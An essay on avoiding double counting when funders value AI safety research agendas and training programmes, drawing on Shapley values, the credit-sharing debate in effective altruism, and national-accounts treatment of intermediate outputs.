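Most evaluations measure what one programme achieved, but in 2020 Open Phil, now Coefficient Giving, started from the people. It invited 242 people to take a survey. They were working on risks from AI and similar problems, or were interested in doing so, and Open Phil and its advisers expected their careers to be especially valuable. 217 of them replied, and advisers weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career.

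Respondents rated 34 organisations, pieces of writing and discussion groups by how much each had helped them. Open Phil scored slight help as 1 point, help as 3 and a lot of help as 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance, and calculated each influence's share of the total. Respondents also named their top influences. When they named a programme that two organisations ran jointly, each organisation got half the credit.

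Shares of a single total add up to 100%, which removes the most obvious way to count a career twice. It can still be unclear how to divide credit when a funder and the organisations it funds are both on the list. Open Phil was one of the 34 influences and had funded some of the others. It couldn't tell how much respondents were crediting it for that funding, and it suggested that readers mostly ignore its own ranking.

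The survey also listed research employers, so it gave employers and training programmes shares of the same careers. OpenAI scored highly once the weights were applied, largely because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate it well. A funder who used the survey's shares to value a training programme, and then added a separate estimate of the employer's research, could still count some of the same work twice.

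The 34 influences together should also get less than full credit for anyone's career. When Open Phil asked people to name the most important factors in their own words, about 62% of the answers were neither specific people nor items on its list, and some were as general as a supportive family.

### Would better evidence remove the overlap?

Almost all of these figures depend on people judging what they would have done otherwise. A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit examined how programmes report their results but didn't estimate what those results were worth, so it gives no estimate that could overlap with a research budget.

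Following up rejected applicants would cost little and would give funders a much better idea of whether a figure like 30 units is realistic, but it would not show whether another budget has claimed the same 30 units. A perfect randomised trial, run while Agenda A is hiring, might find that the training programme's graduates go on to do 30 units more research than the control group. A second trial, which assigns trained people at random to jobs on Agenda A, might also find a gain of 30 units. Both results could be correct even though the two budgets together produced only 30 units.

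### One total for one funder

A funder who pays for both budgets can avoid the problem by calculating a consolidated total, which covers the agenda and the programme together and compares them with a world that has neither. The funder lists the people, notes which budgets contribute to each person's training and work, and counts their extra later research once. For Agenda A and its training programme, this gives 181 units of benefit for a cost of 120.

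The funder can count the trained researchers' value in either estimate. The simplest choice is to keep it in Agenda A's estimate and replace the figure in the programme's estimate with a note saying where the value is counted. If the funder would rather count it under the programme, they must subtract it from both the success and failure branches of the agenda's estimate. Assuming the researchers are worth 30 units whether the agenda succeeds or fails, the agenda's value falls to 0.1 × 970 + 0.9 × 60 = 151, and adding the programme's 30 gives 181. A funder who forgot to change the success branch would get 154 + 30 = 184.

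Matching names becomes important when there are more than two budgets. Of 647 people who had done one of nine AI safety fellowships, 139 had done at least one other. A funder who supported several of these programmes and added up their alumni would count some people two or three times, even before considering any research budget.

A consolidated total is also a better guide to what to cut. The funder can work out what the training programme is worth by removing it and recalculating the total. Suppose that without it Agenda A would have to hire untrained staff, which would eliminate the 30 units of later research and lower the chance of success to 8%. The new total would be 0.08 × 970 + 0.92 × 60 = 132.8. Closing the programme would save 20 units of cost but lose 48.2 units of benefit, 30 from the later research and 18.2 from the lower chance of success. On separate spreadsheets, with the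 people listed only under the agenda, the programme's benefit was zero.

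## If two budgets are both indispensable, how should the credit be divided?

If Agenda A's trained people need both the training programme and the agenda, closing either budget loses their 30 units of later research. Each budget then has a *marginal value* of 30, which is the difference it makes given how the other would act without it. Charity evaluators usually call this counterfactual impact. The two marginal values add up to 60, twice the real total. (All these figures are invented.)

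People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, have argued for years about how much credit organisations in this position should claim. Some want them to divide the 30 units. Others think each can claim all 30, as long as nobody adds the claims together.

### Can both budgets claim all 30 units?

Letting each organisation claim full credit can mislead donors, who tend to read one report at a time. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to charity after dealing with four organisations that each spent $500 on recruiting donors. If all four were necessary, each can truthfully report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. A donor who reads only one of these reports will think the money was well spent.

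Defenders of full claims reply that each claim is correct and the only mistake is adding them. The marginal value of Agenda A or the training programme is the loss from closing it while the other continues. Closing both would lose 30 units in total, because once one has closed, closing the other does no further damage.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against dividing credit. In his example, which Philosophy Now retells, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere without help. If credit for the joint rescue is divided equally, each person gets 25 lives, so going elsewhere looks twice as good. But if the other three are coming anyway, going elsewhere saves fifty people and lets a hundred die.

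A funder could make the same mistake with the training programme, which costs 20 units. Suppose the money would otherwise go to a project that returns 1.2 units of benefit per unit spent. If the programme is credited with half of the 30 units of benefit, it appears to return 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 per unit spent, so the funder closes it. The 20 units then produce 24 units of benefit elsewhere, but all 30 units that depended on the programme are lost.

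### How the Shapley value works

In the post *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argued for dividing credit using a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. If the contributors join one at a time, each raises the total by some amount. A contributor's share is that amount averaged over every possible order of joining.

The agenda's and the programme's budgets can be added in either order. Because both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds all 30 units. Averaging over the two orders credits each budget with (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15 units.

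The general formula saves listing every order. Write n for the number of contributors, v(S) for what a group S could produce by itself, and s for the number of contributors in that group. Then contributor i's share is:

the sum, over every group S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group has joined before i, and the second is what i adds to the group. (An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts as 1.) For Agenda A, the possible groups are the empty group and the programme alone. Each has a weight of 1/2, and the agenda adds 0 to the empty group and 30 to the programme, which gives 15 again.

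The method's main attraction is that it follows from four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out along with the formula:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Nullity:** a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** when two results are valued together, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in the two results.

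No other rule satisfies all four conditions. Efficiency rules out the total of 60. Additivity lets an evaluator divide the 30 units without dividing the rest of Agenda A's 181.

The shares need not be equal. Suppose the programme's graduates would have produced 10 of the 30 units even without the agenda, because some would have found good jobs elsewhere. The agenda adds nothing if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 10. The programme adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The marginal values, 20 for the agenda and 30 for the programme, still add up to more than the 30 units produced.

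Budgets are probably more often partly replaceable than strictly indispensable. If one training programme had never existed, another might have taken many of its students, or they might have entered the field a few years later. Careful estimates of marginal value allow for this, so the credit claimed for each budget overlaps less, but the claims may still not add up to the total.

### Which number leads to better decisions?

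Sempere thinks marginal values can lead altruists into bad joint decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. If both give to project P, it produces 15 units of good. If they each give to a different project, each project produces 10, for a total of 20. Alice sees a marginal value of 15 from joining Bob in P and only 10 from the alternative, and Bob reasons the same way. They both choose P, and the world is 5 units worse off. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the other projects, so maximising those would lead them to the better outcome.

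The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) answers a similar objection to Parfit by examining what the others would do. The same argument applies to Alice. If Bob would leave P when she did, her leaving raises the total from 15 to 20, so marginal value favours leaving. If Bob will give to P whatever she does, she should join him, because 15 is better than the 10 she could produce elsewhere. Sempere's example therefore works only if Alice wrongly predicts what Bob will do.

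I find that reply convincing as theory, but it demands a lot of the forecaster. An example from the effective altruism debate shows how much can depend on other people's responses. Two organisations would spend $6 each, one researching charities and the other publicising the research. Together they would raise $10 for the charities, but neither could raise anything alone. A donor is deciding whether to pay the $6 for publicity or give it directly to the charities.

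| What happens to the research | What the charities gain from paying for publicity | Better than giving them $6? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already paid for it | $10 | Yes |
| It goes ahead only if the publicity does, using $6 the charities would have received | $10 − $6 = $4 | No |
| It goes ahead only if the publicity does, using $6 that would have done almost no good | About $10 | Yes |
| It goes ahead only if the publicity does, replacing work that would have raised $9 | $10 − $9 = $1 | No |

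Splitting the $10 equally gives each organisation $5 of credit for $6 of spending. A donor who relied on that split would refuse in all four cases, while one who assumed the research would happen anyway would accept in all four, and each would be wrong in two. For a single donor who had to pay for both organisations, spending $12 to raise $10 would be a bad deal.

When someone has already paid for the research, supporters of the Shapley value argue that the payment is no longer a decision, so the donor should treat it as part of the circumstances and leave the organisation that made it out of the calculation. That leaves one contributor, whose Shapley value is the full $10. This is reasonable, but it works because a single contributor's Shapley value equals its marginal value.

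Treating other people's decisions as fixed can also do harm when it becomes a habit. Sempere imagines Alice waiting until Bob has paid for his half of P, then claiming all the benefit. If large funders did this every year, other funders would learn to hold back too. An estimate of marginal value should include that reaction, but a funder assessing one grant could easily miss it. The Shapley value is the same whoever pays first, so waiting brings no extra credit.

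### The voting objection

Elections are a standard test for shared credit. Suppose one candidate would do $10 billion more good than the other, and a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. The expected marginal value of the vote is $1,000, which is well worth five minutes. But if a deciding voter had to share credit for the $10 billion with ten million others on the winning side, their share would be only $1,000. The expected value of voting would then fall to a hundredth of a cent, and hardly anyone would have an altruistic reason to vote.

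That calculation discounts the vote twice, once for the small chance of deciding the election and again for the number of voters. A supporter of shared credit would make only one of these deductions. If the candidate wins by a single vote with ten million supporters, every supporter was necessary, and the Shapley value gives each of them $1,000. (This equals the expected marginal value only because the number of supporters happens to match the odds.)

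A small contribution to a nearly finished project is a harder case. Suppose a billion people have already contributed to a project that will produce $1 billion of benefit if one more person spends $2. An equal share of the credit would be worth just under $1, so someone who compared that share with the $2 cost would let the project fail. The supporter can again exclude the earlier contributors because their decisions are in the past, which again makes the Shapley value equal to the marginal value.

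### Contributors who can replace each other

Marginal values can also add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. If each would have invented it without the other, each had a marginal value of roughly zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each released a copy of the language model GPT-2, and the first copy did all the damage, none of the ten made a difference individually. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

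Dividing the credit equally between Newton and Leibniz seems fair, but an equal share of credit is a poor reason to fund duplicate work. In another version of the rescue, four people are enough to save all hundred lives and a fifth joins them. Equal division credits the fifth person with 20 of those lives, but as Philosophy Now points out, that person has saved nobody. The fifth person should instead save even one life elsewhere if they can.

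Suppose Agenda A can recruit from two training programmes, and either could supply all the people it needs. Each programme has a marginal value of zero, while the agenda's is 30. Closing one programme would save money without losing any value, but it would raise the other's marginal value to 30. A funder therefore needs to recalculate marginal values after each decision, because closing both programmes at once on the grounds that each had a marginal value of zero would lose the full 30.

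Research teams that work on the same problem can run into trouble with both methods. Suppose three teams could each try independently, with a 50% chance of success. A solution is worth 8 units however many teams find it, and each team costs 2 units. (These are separate invented figures.)

| Teams at work | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
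| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, it sees a marginal value of 1 and a cost of 2, so all three stay out and the net benefit is zero. If each team instead uses its Shapley value among the three, it sees a value of 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.33, so all three go ahead and the net benefit is 1. The best net benefit is 2, which the teams can reach by agreeing that only one or two of them will do the work. A funder who pays for all three teams can read the best result off the table.

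Sempere gives an informal proof that the total value would be as large as possible if everyone maximised their Shapley value per dollar. The three teams are one reason to doubt this. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove more generally that when someone can produce a piece of work in several ways, no rule satisfying efficiency, nullity and additivity can always reward the choice that is best for society. The problem remains even when they replace additivity with a weaker condition.

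Their proof uses cases like that of a laboratory that can either build its own tool, worth 1 unit, or adopt another laboratory's tool, worth 40. The laboratory gets 1 unit of credit if it builds its own, but all 40 units go to the other laboratory if it adopts the better tool, so a team that wants credit will build the worse one. A rule that divided the value equally among everyone who could have contributed in any version would reward the better choice, but it would violate additivity. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this rule to how scientists cite relevant earlier work without giving each citation a numerical weight.

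### Shares depend on where one budget ends and another begins

Now suppose the training budget consists of two programmes, a course and a mentoring scheme, and the trainees need both. There are then three indispensable contributors instead of two. Each joins last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 10 units. The agenda's share falls from 15 to 10, although the same people receive the same training and do the same research.

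| Who counts as a contributor (invented figures) | Agenda A's share | All training, combined |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda and one training budget | 15 | 15 |
| The agenda and two training programmes, both necessary | 10 | 20 |
| The agenda and five training programmes, all necessary | 5 | 25 |
| The agenda and two training programmes, either of which would do | 20 | 10 |
| Each of the 120 units of cost, all necessary | 25 | 5 |

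In the last row, every unit of money counts as a separate contributor. Agenda A costs 100 units and the training costs 20, so the agenda gets five-sixths of the credit. Sempere's informal proof also switches from whole budgets to single dollars, assuming that this leads to the same spending. Here, switching from two budgets to 120 contributors changes the credit per unit of cost a lot, from 0.75 to 0.25 for training and from 0.15 to 0.25 for the agenda.

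Sempere acknowledges that grouping affects the results, and gives a made-up example in which a charity's reminders help an Indian state vaccinate 500,000 more people. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's cost rises to $2.20. The government bodies' cost is about $17, so the charity still ranks well ahead of them in that example. But a funder choosing between the charity and another project at $1 per vaccination would pick the charity under the first grouping and the other project under the second.

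This becomes a practical problem when payments depend on credit. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study markets that pay people for the data used to train AI models. In their example, two suppliers are both indispensable, and each gets half the payment. One of them then splits into two accounts, both necessary, and collects two-thirds. They prove that no method can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent suppliers from gaining by splitting into more accounts.

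Splitting can backfire, as the row with two interchangeable programmes shows. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) finds the same in voting systems where some members have more votes than others. A member who divides their votes between two identities can increase their total Shapley share by at most a factor of two, or lose most of it. The result depends on whether the winning side needs both identities or only one.

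One remedy is to fix the smallest unit in advance. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a share for each piece of training data and adds up the shares of all the pieces a supplier owns. A supplier's total then stays the same however the other suppliers divide themselves into companies. This works well for data because a data set has natural pieces. The smallest piece of a training programme is much less clear. It could be a teacher, a course or a unit of money, and each choice could give a different answer.

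Another remedy is to divide the credit in two stages, first between the agenda and training, and then among the training programmes. Game theorists call the general version the Owen value. This division would keep the agenda at 15 and give the two necessary programmes 7.5 each. But someone still has to decide whether the programmes belong together, and the mentoring scheme's manager might think that mentoring has more in common with the agenda.

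The division also depends on who can receive credit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying a person $100 to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot $100 to do the same. If credit is divided only among people, using the robot appears to do twice as much good, even though the patient is equally well off either way.

### How much does an evaluator need to know?

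Even when the contributors are settled, calculating the Shapley value requires estimating what every possible group of them would have achieved. Two budgets form only four groups, including the empty one, but ten budgets form 1,024. Nobody has evidence about most of these groups. A training programme's manager may have some idea what its students would have done without Agenda A, but probably not what they would have done without Agenda A, two of its funders and a university.

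In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) make this objection, although they accept the Shapley value in principle. They describe two farmers who can move a heavy lump of hardened magma only by lifting it together. The Shapley value gives the farmers equal shares, and it works here because they know the job takes exactly two people. Campaigners against a harmful custom don't know how many people have to abandon it before everyone else does, so they can't say what a smaller or larger campaign would have achieved.

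Côté and Steuwer are just as critical of a common way of estimating marginal value, assuming that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one. A farmer who reasoned this way after seeing one person fail to move the lump would conclude that hiring a second was pointless. AI alignment research may have similar thresholds, producing little until a method works. Past results would then be a poor guide to the marginal value of the next grant.

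Estimating the marginal value of one budget only requires comparing the world with that budget to the world without it, which is often already difficult. Estimating the Shapley value requires that comparison and many others that don't affect whether to make the grant.

### Choosing a number for the purpose

A comment on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* suggests that one side is asking how to divide credit fairly, while the other is asking how to choose between actions. I think this is right, and that it settles most of the dispute.

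A funder deciding whether to keep the training programme needs its marginal value, which depends on how others would respond if it closed. If Agenda A would carry on and lose the whole benefit, the marginal value is 30 units. But suppose Agenda A would instead train its own recruits and recover 20 of those units, using money that would otherwise have done 8 units of good elsewhere. The programme's marginal value would then be 30 − 20 + 8 = 18 units. An estimate that ignored the agenda's response would be 12 units too high.

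A funder deciding on both budgets together, or calculating the return on a whole portfolio, needs only the budgets' joint value, which is 30 for this part of the estimate.

Shares are useful mainly for reports, prizes and agreements about who pays for what. If the agenda and the programme must each publish a figure that readers will add up, 15 units each is a sensible convention, provided they state how they grouped the contributors. Otherwise it is simpler for each to report 30 units produced jointly with the other. This avoids a false total without implying that closing either budget would lose only 15 units.

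## How does a concept get counted as an output and again as an input?

One agenda can produce a concept that another agenda later uses. Suppose the concept from Agenda A helps the researchers of a second agenda, B, and raises B's chance of success from 10% to 12%. If B's success is worth 1,000 units, the concept adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. (B's figures are invented, like A's.)

The 20 units that Agenda A's estimate lists for the concept are an *imputed value*, which an evaluator assigns to a byproduct because of a later success it helps bring about. An engineer can use A's tool to find faults in a chatbot today, but nobody benefits from the concept until someone uses it to achieve something else. The concept is therefore an *intermediate output*, a result that is valuable because it helps produce a later one.

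### One concept, two agendas

A funder who supports both agendas can value B at 120 units and the concept at zero, or B at 100 and the concept at 20. Either way, the total is 120. Entering 120 for B and 20 for the concept gives 140, which counts the concept's 20 units twice.

With the rest of Agenda A included, the possible totals are as follows.

| Where the concept's 20 units appear (invented figures) | Agenda A | Agenda B | Total |
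|---|---|---|---|
| In A's estimate only | 181 | 100 | 281 |
| In B's estimate only | 161 | 120 | 281 |
| In both | 181 | 120 | 301 |
| In neither | 161 | 100 | 261 |

The table assumes that the two goals are separate and that the concept helps B equally whether or not A succeeds. Moving the concept's value to B therefore subtracts 20 units from each of A's branches, which leaves 0.1 × 980 + 0.9 × 70 = 161.

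Each evaluator in the third row may have done good work. B would have only a 10% chance without Agenda A, so A's marginal value is 181. By the time someone evaluates B, the concept already exists, so B's marginal value is 120.

This overlap is harder to find than a researcher who is counted twice, whose name the funder can look for on two lists. B's spreadsheet may not mention the concept. B's evaluator asks some experts for B's chance of success, and the experts, who have read A's papers, say 12%. To detect the overlap, the funder would have to ask them what they would have said without A's work, and few experts could reliably tell 10% from 12%.

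A funder who supports both agendas therefore has a practical reason to leave the concept's value in B's estimate, because the 12% is then the only figure anyone has to supply. A funder who supports only Agenda A needs a figure for the concept, which depends on whether B goes ahead. If B is the concept's only use and has a 50% chance of going ahead, the concept is worth 10 units instead of 20.

### Two stages of one agenda

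The same error can occur within a single agenda. In a separate invented example, an agenda has two stages. Stage one has a 50% chance of finding a concept. If it does, stage two has a 20% chance of reaching the goal, which is worth 1,000 units. Without the concept, stage two can't succeed. The expected value before costs is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100 units.

The evaluator now wants to give stage one credit. Once researchers have the concept, they have a 20% chance of gaining 1,000 units, so the concept is worth 200. They have a 50% chance of finding it, so its imputed value at the outset is 100. That figure is correct, but it is also the agenda's whole expected value, so an estimate that lists 100 for the concept and another 100 for success comes to 200, double the correct total.

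The error is smaller if the concept is helpful but not essential. Suppose stage two would have a 5% chance of success without it. The expected value is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = 125, and the concept's imputed value is 0.5 × (200 − 50) = 75. Adding the two gives 200 again, which is 60% too high.

### Why the error stays large for long shots

When an estimate adds a tool's stand-alone value to a figure for success that already includes it, the tool is counted twice only if the project succeeds, so the error is small when success is unlikely. If the tool's value is instead imputed from the project's success, the double-counted amount and the correct total shrink in proportion as success becomes less likely, so the relative error stays the same.

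Write V for the value of success, p for its chance with the contribution that the concept makes, and q for its chance without that contribution. If success is the only payoff, the correct total is pV. The imputed value is (p − q)V, so the relative error is:

(p − q) ÷ p

For Agenda B, the error is (12 − 10) ÷ 12, or about 17%. If the concept had raised B's chance from 1% to 1.2%, the error would still be about 17%. In the two-stage example with an essential concept, q is zero, so the error is always 100%. For example, cutting stage two's chance from 20% to 2% reduces the correct total from 100 to 10 and the mistaken total from 200 to 20.

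Stand-alone byproducts reduce the error as a share of the total. If the agenda with the 2% second stage also left 90 units of these byproducts after a failure, its correct total would be 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 90 = 99.1. Listing the concept separately would add 10 units, or about 10%. That is still about eleven times the 0.9 units that double counting the stand-alone byproducts would add.

Tools can cause this error too. If A's software had raised B's chance to 12%, the arithmetic would be the same. Many tools have both stand-alone and imputed value, since an engineer may use one to repair a product while B's researchers use it in their experiments. An evaluator therefore has to classify each use of a tool, and can't assume that tools have only stand-alone value and concepts only imputed value.

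### Learning when to stop

Research also produces information about whether to continue. Suppose stage one costs 4 units and stage two costs 6. A funder who commits to both at the start expects 100 − 10 = 90 units after costs. But if stage one doesn't find the essential concept, the funder can cancel stage two and save 6 units. Stage one fails to find it half the time, so the option to stop is worth 3 units on average.

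A *decision tree* sets out each choice and chance event in order, and the evaluator works backwards from the end:

- If stage one finds the concept, continuing is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 6 = 194 units and stopping is worth nothing, so the funder continues.
- If stage one fails, continuing loses 6 units and stopping loses nothing more, so the funder stops.
- At the start, the agenda is worth 0.5 × 194 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = 93 units.

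The 93 units for the plan with the option to stop already include the 3 units gained from stopping. An evaluator who added a line for "information gained in stage one" would count those 3 units twice and get 96. Adding 3 to the 90 units of the fixed plan is fine, because that plan has no option to stop.

Information has value here only if it can change what the funder does. If stage two had a 5% chance without the concept, continuing after a failed first stage would be worth 50 − 6 = 44 units. The funder would continue either way, so the option to stop would be worth nothing. Stopping is better only when the remaining chance of success is below 0.6%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* applies similar reasoning to irreversible decisions, such as destroying a habitat, where delay has value only if it can bring useful information.

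A decision tree covers only the decisions drawn in it. If another laboratory was about to spend 6 units on the same second stage and cancels after reading that stage one failed, its saving is a separate benefit, worth another 3 units on average. Likewise, if Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders led other teams to drop similar projects, an estimate limited to DeepMind's own decisions would leave out what those teams saved.

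### Wheat, flour and bread

National accountants routinely deal with intermediate outputs. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what an economy produces in a given period, and most of what firms sell to one another goes into other products. *Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2015), a primer from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), uses an economy that makes only bread to explain how to avoid counting these outputs twice.

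| Producer | Pays for inputs | Sells output for | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer (wheat) | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Miller (flour) | $1 | $3 | $2 |
| Baker (bread) | $3 | $7 | $4 |
| Total | $4 | $11 | $7 |

The $11 in total sales includes the value of the wheat three times and the flour twice. The economy has produced $7 worth of bread, a figure accountants can reach by counting only the final product or by summing the value each producer adds to its inputs.

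The funder of Agendas A and B has the same two options. The funder can value B at 120 and the concept at nothing, which is like counting only the bread, or value the concept at 20 and B at 100, which is like summing the value added at each stage.

BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) compares GDP with gross output, which counts a tyre when it leaves the factory and again as part of a new car. In 2007, US gross output was $26.2 trillion and GDP was $14.5 trillion, so adding up every industry's output would have overstated production by about 81%.

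McCulla and Smith explain that GDP also includes goods sold to foreign residents, so flour sold to a foreign baker counts even though the baker will turn it into bread. A funder can treat agendas outside its portfolio the same way. If the concept helps B, which the funder supports, and also adds 20 units to an agenda that someone else supports, the funder can enter B at 120 and the concept at 20 for its use elsewhere. The other funder's estimate may also include those 20 units, so the two funders shouldn't add their totals.

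Timing can cause a similar problem, since years may pass between A's concept and B's evaluation. When a carmaker builds a car in one period and sells it in the next, the accountants add the car to inventories in the first period. In the second, they record the sale and subtract the same amount from inventories, so GDP doesn't count the car again. A funder who keeps a running total could likewise add 20 units when A publishes the concept, then subtract them when recording B's 120.

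### Final for one use, intermediate for another

The final products of a wetland are much harder to identify than a final product such as bread. People who estimate the value of ecosystems have often added up processes, their results and the benefits of those results as if they were separate. Vague definitions and inconsistent categories make this double counting more likely.

*What are ecosystem services?* (Boyd and Banzhaf, 2007) proposes counting only final services, which it defines as components of nature that people directly enjoy, consume or use. In its main example, someone fishes for bass in a lake. The bass population is a final service. The lake's water quality affects the fishing by keeping the bass alive, so its value is already part of the value of the bass. But water quality is a final service for a household that drinks from the lake, because the household uses the water directly.

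The same thing can therefore be final in one row of an account and intermediate in another. Boyd and Banzhaf note that GDP likewise counts apples that shops sell as apples, but not apples that a factory makes into applesauce. A's tool is final when it repairs a chatbot and intermediate when B's researchers use it. The estimate can include both uses, as long as the second one isn't also counted in B's chance of success.

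Boyd and Banzhaf don't use the angler's catch to measure what the lake provides, because a bigger catch might be due to better tackle. An evaluator could similarly overcredit a concept by assigning it all 120 units of B's value because B "builds on" it. B would have been worth 100 units without the concept, and B's own researchers do the work. In the general formula that Boyd and Banzhaf take from production theory, an input's value is the extra output from a little more of the input, multiplied by the value of that output. For a concept, the extra output is the change in B's chance of success, so the formula again gives 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

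Whether an output counts as final also depends on what the total is for. Boyd and Banzhaf describe an index of everything nature contributes, which would include the soil and pollinators that farmers rely on. A "green GDP", which adds nature's unpriced benefits to ordinary GDP, would leave these out because the price of food already reflects them. Similarly, a report on what conceptual research has achieved could list A's concept at 20 units, but adding that report's total to the 120 for B would count the concept twice.

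Boyd and Banzhaf repeat several times that leaving an intermediate output off the list doesn't mean it has no value. A funder who saw a zero next to the concept and told Agenda A to stop working on it would reduce the combined total from 281 to 261.

### Concepts are not used up

Unlike flour, which a baker uses up, the concept is still available after B's researchers use it. If it also raises the chance of success of a third agenda, C, from 10% to 12%, and C's success is worth another 1,000 units, the concept is worth 40 units across B and C. The funder can avoid double counting by valuing B and C at 120 each and the concept at zero, or B and C at 100 each and the concept at 40.

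Two uses of a concept can still overlap if they serve the same goal. Suppose agendas B and C are independent attempts at a goal worth 1,000 units, whether one or both reach it. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, for an expected value of 190 units. If the concept raises each agenda's chance to 12%, the combined chance is 22.56% and the expected value is 225.6 units. The concept therefore adds 35.6 units, not the 40 obtained by counting a 20-unit gain for each agenda, because both agendas sometimes succeed and the goal's value counts only once.

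National accounts have separate rules for inputs that last. An oven helps make bread for years, so accountants record it as investment and include it in GDP. Until 2013 the US accounts treated research as an ordinary business expense, like flour. But research is more like an oven because it adds to a stock of knowledge that firms can keep using, as *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) explains. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began to count it as investment in 2013.

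In its answers to common questions, BEA says that including research in GDP is not double counting, because firms use research, as they do any other investment, to produce other things over a long period. This responds to the objection that including research seems to allow counting both a concept and the success it leads to.

Barro (2020), in *Double-Counting of Investment*, disagrees and extends the objection to every kind of investment. A machine enters GDP when a factory makes it, and its services enter again as part of later output. In Barro's model, the present value of those services (what they are worth today) equals the machine's original cost. GDP over the years therefore counts the machine twice, even if it never wears out. The accounts subtract the steel used in a car, and Barro sees no difference in principle between that steel and the machine.

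Barro builds on the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued in 1941 that consumption at various dates is the only true final good. Barro's alternative measure, called permanent income, is:

permanent income = GDP − (δ + g) × K

Here K is the capital stock, δ is the fraction of it that wears out each year, and g is the economy's long-run growth rate. The subtraction removes the investment the economy needs to replace worn-out capital and keep the stock growing. In a VoxEU column, Barro estimated that GDP overstates the potential for consumption by 28%.

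The two positions suit different totals. GDP covers production in one period, so a new oven counts as part of this year's production. Barro adds up the value of all future consumption, so the oven counts only through the bread it will help to make. An expected-value estimate of a research agenda resembles Barro's sum because it adds up the value of the final results the agenda may produce. A funder can reasonably list a concept in an annual report of things produced, but shouldn't add it as an asset to an estimate that already includes the success it makes more likely.

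### No market price

The miller pays $1 for the wheat, and accountants can look up the price. Most research has no such price because the organisations that do it usually keep the results for their own use. BEA says that research is, in principle, worth the present value of its future benefits. Since nobody can observe those benefits, BEA records what the research cost.

It includes research that led nowhere, because it has no information on which projects failed, and compares this with counting the cost of a dry oil well. This works for measuring how much an economy invests, but it can't help a funder choose between agendas, because every agenda would appear to be worth exactly what it cost. In the two-stage example, stage one would count as 4 units of knowledge whether or not it found the concept.

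The evaluator therefore has to work backwards from a later success, without a market to keep the figures in proportion. In the bread economy, the farmer can't charge $7 for the wheat, because the miller and the baker also need to be paid. But an evaluator can easily credit an essential concept with all 100 units that success is worth on average, and credit the stage-two work with the same 100, because success depends on both. The dispute over dividing credit between indispensable budgets applies here too, but the funder needs only the joint figure of 100 to avoid doubling the total.

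### From superposition to monitors

Interpretability research contains a chain of concepts and tools that evaluators could count several times. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used small artificial networks to study *superposition*, the supposed packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

Superposition gave researchers a reason to try untangling networks with sparse autoencoders. Several teams applied them to small language models in 2023, and Anthropic applied them to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Researchers hoped to use the results to audit models.

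Suppose, with invented figures, that such an audit finds a fault nobody would otherwise have found, and that finding it is worth 10 units to users. If the audit needed the autoencoder, and nobody would have built the autoencoder without the idea of superposition, then the audit has a final value of 10, and the autoencoder and the idea each have an imputed value of 10. Adding all three gives 30, although users have gained only 10. Each further essential step would add another 10, just as each stage between the wheat and the loaf adds to the $11.

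One idea can lead to another without being necessary for it. Neuroscientists were already using sparse coding, a related method, in the 1990s, so someone might have tried it on language models without any theory of superposition. An evaluator should credit superposition only with the difference it made, which may have been that the work happened a year or two earlier.

By December 2026 the field had partly moved away from this chain, towards studying neurons directly and towards tools that translate a model's activity into text. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the concept may have a negative imputed value, because it led them to spend time on less useful work. A misleading concept that lowered Agenda B's chance of success from 10% to 9% would be worth −10 units. But that work also produced methods and trained people who may have been useful elsewhere.

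It is also unclear how much the newer tools drew on the older ones. Sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's text tool both learn by reconstructing a network's activity, but autoencoders date from the 1980s, so the resemblance is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders led to the text tool. Much of the credit for today's monitors could belong to sparse autoencoders, or almost none.

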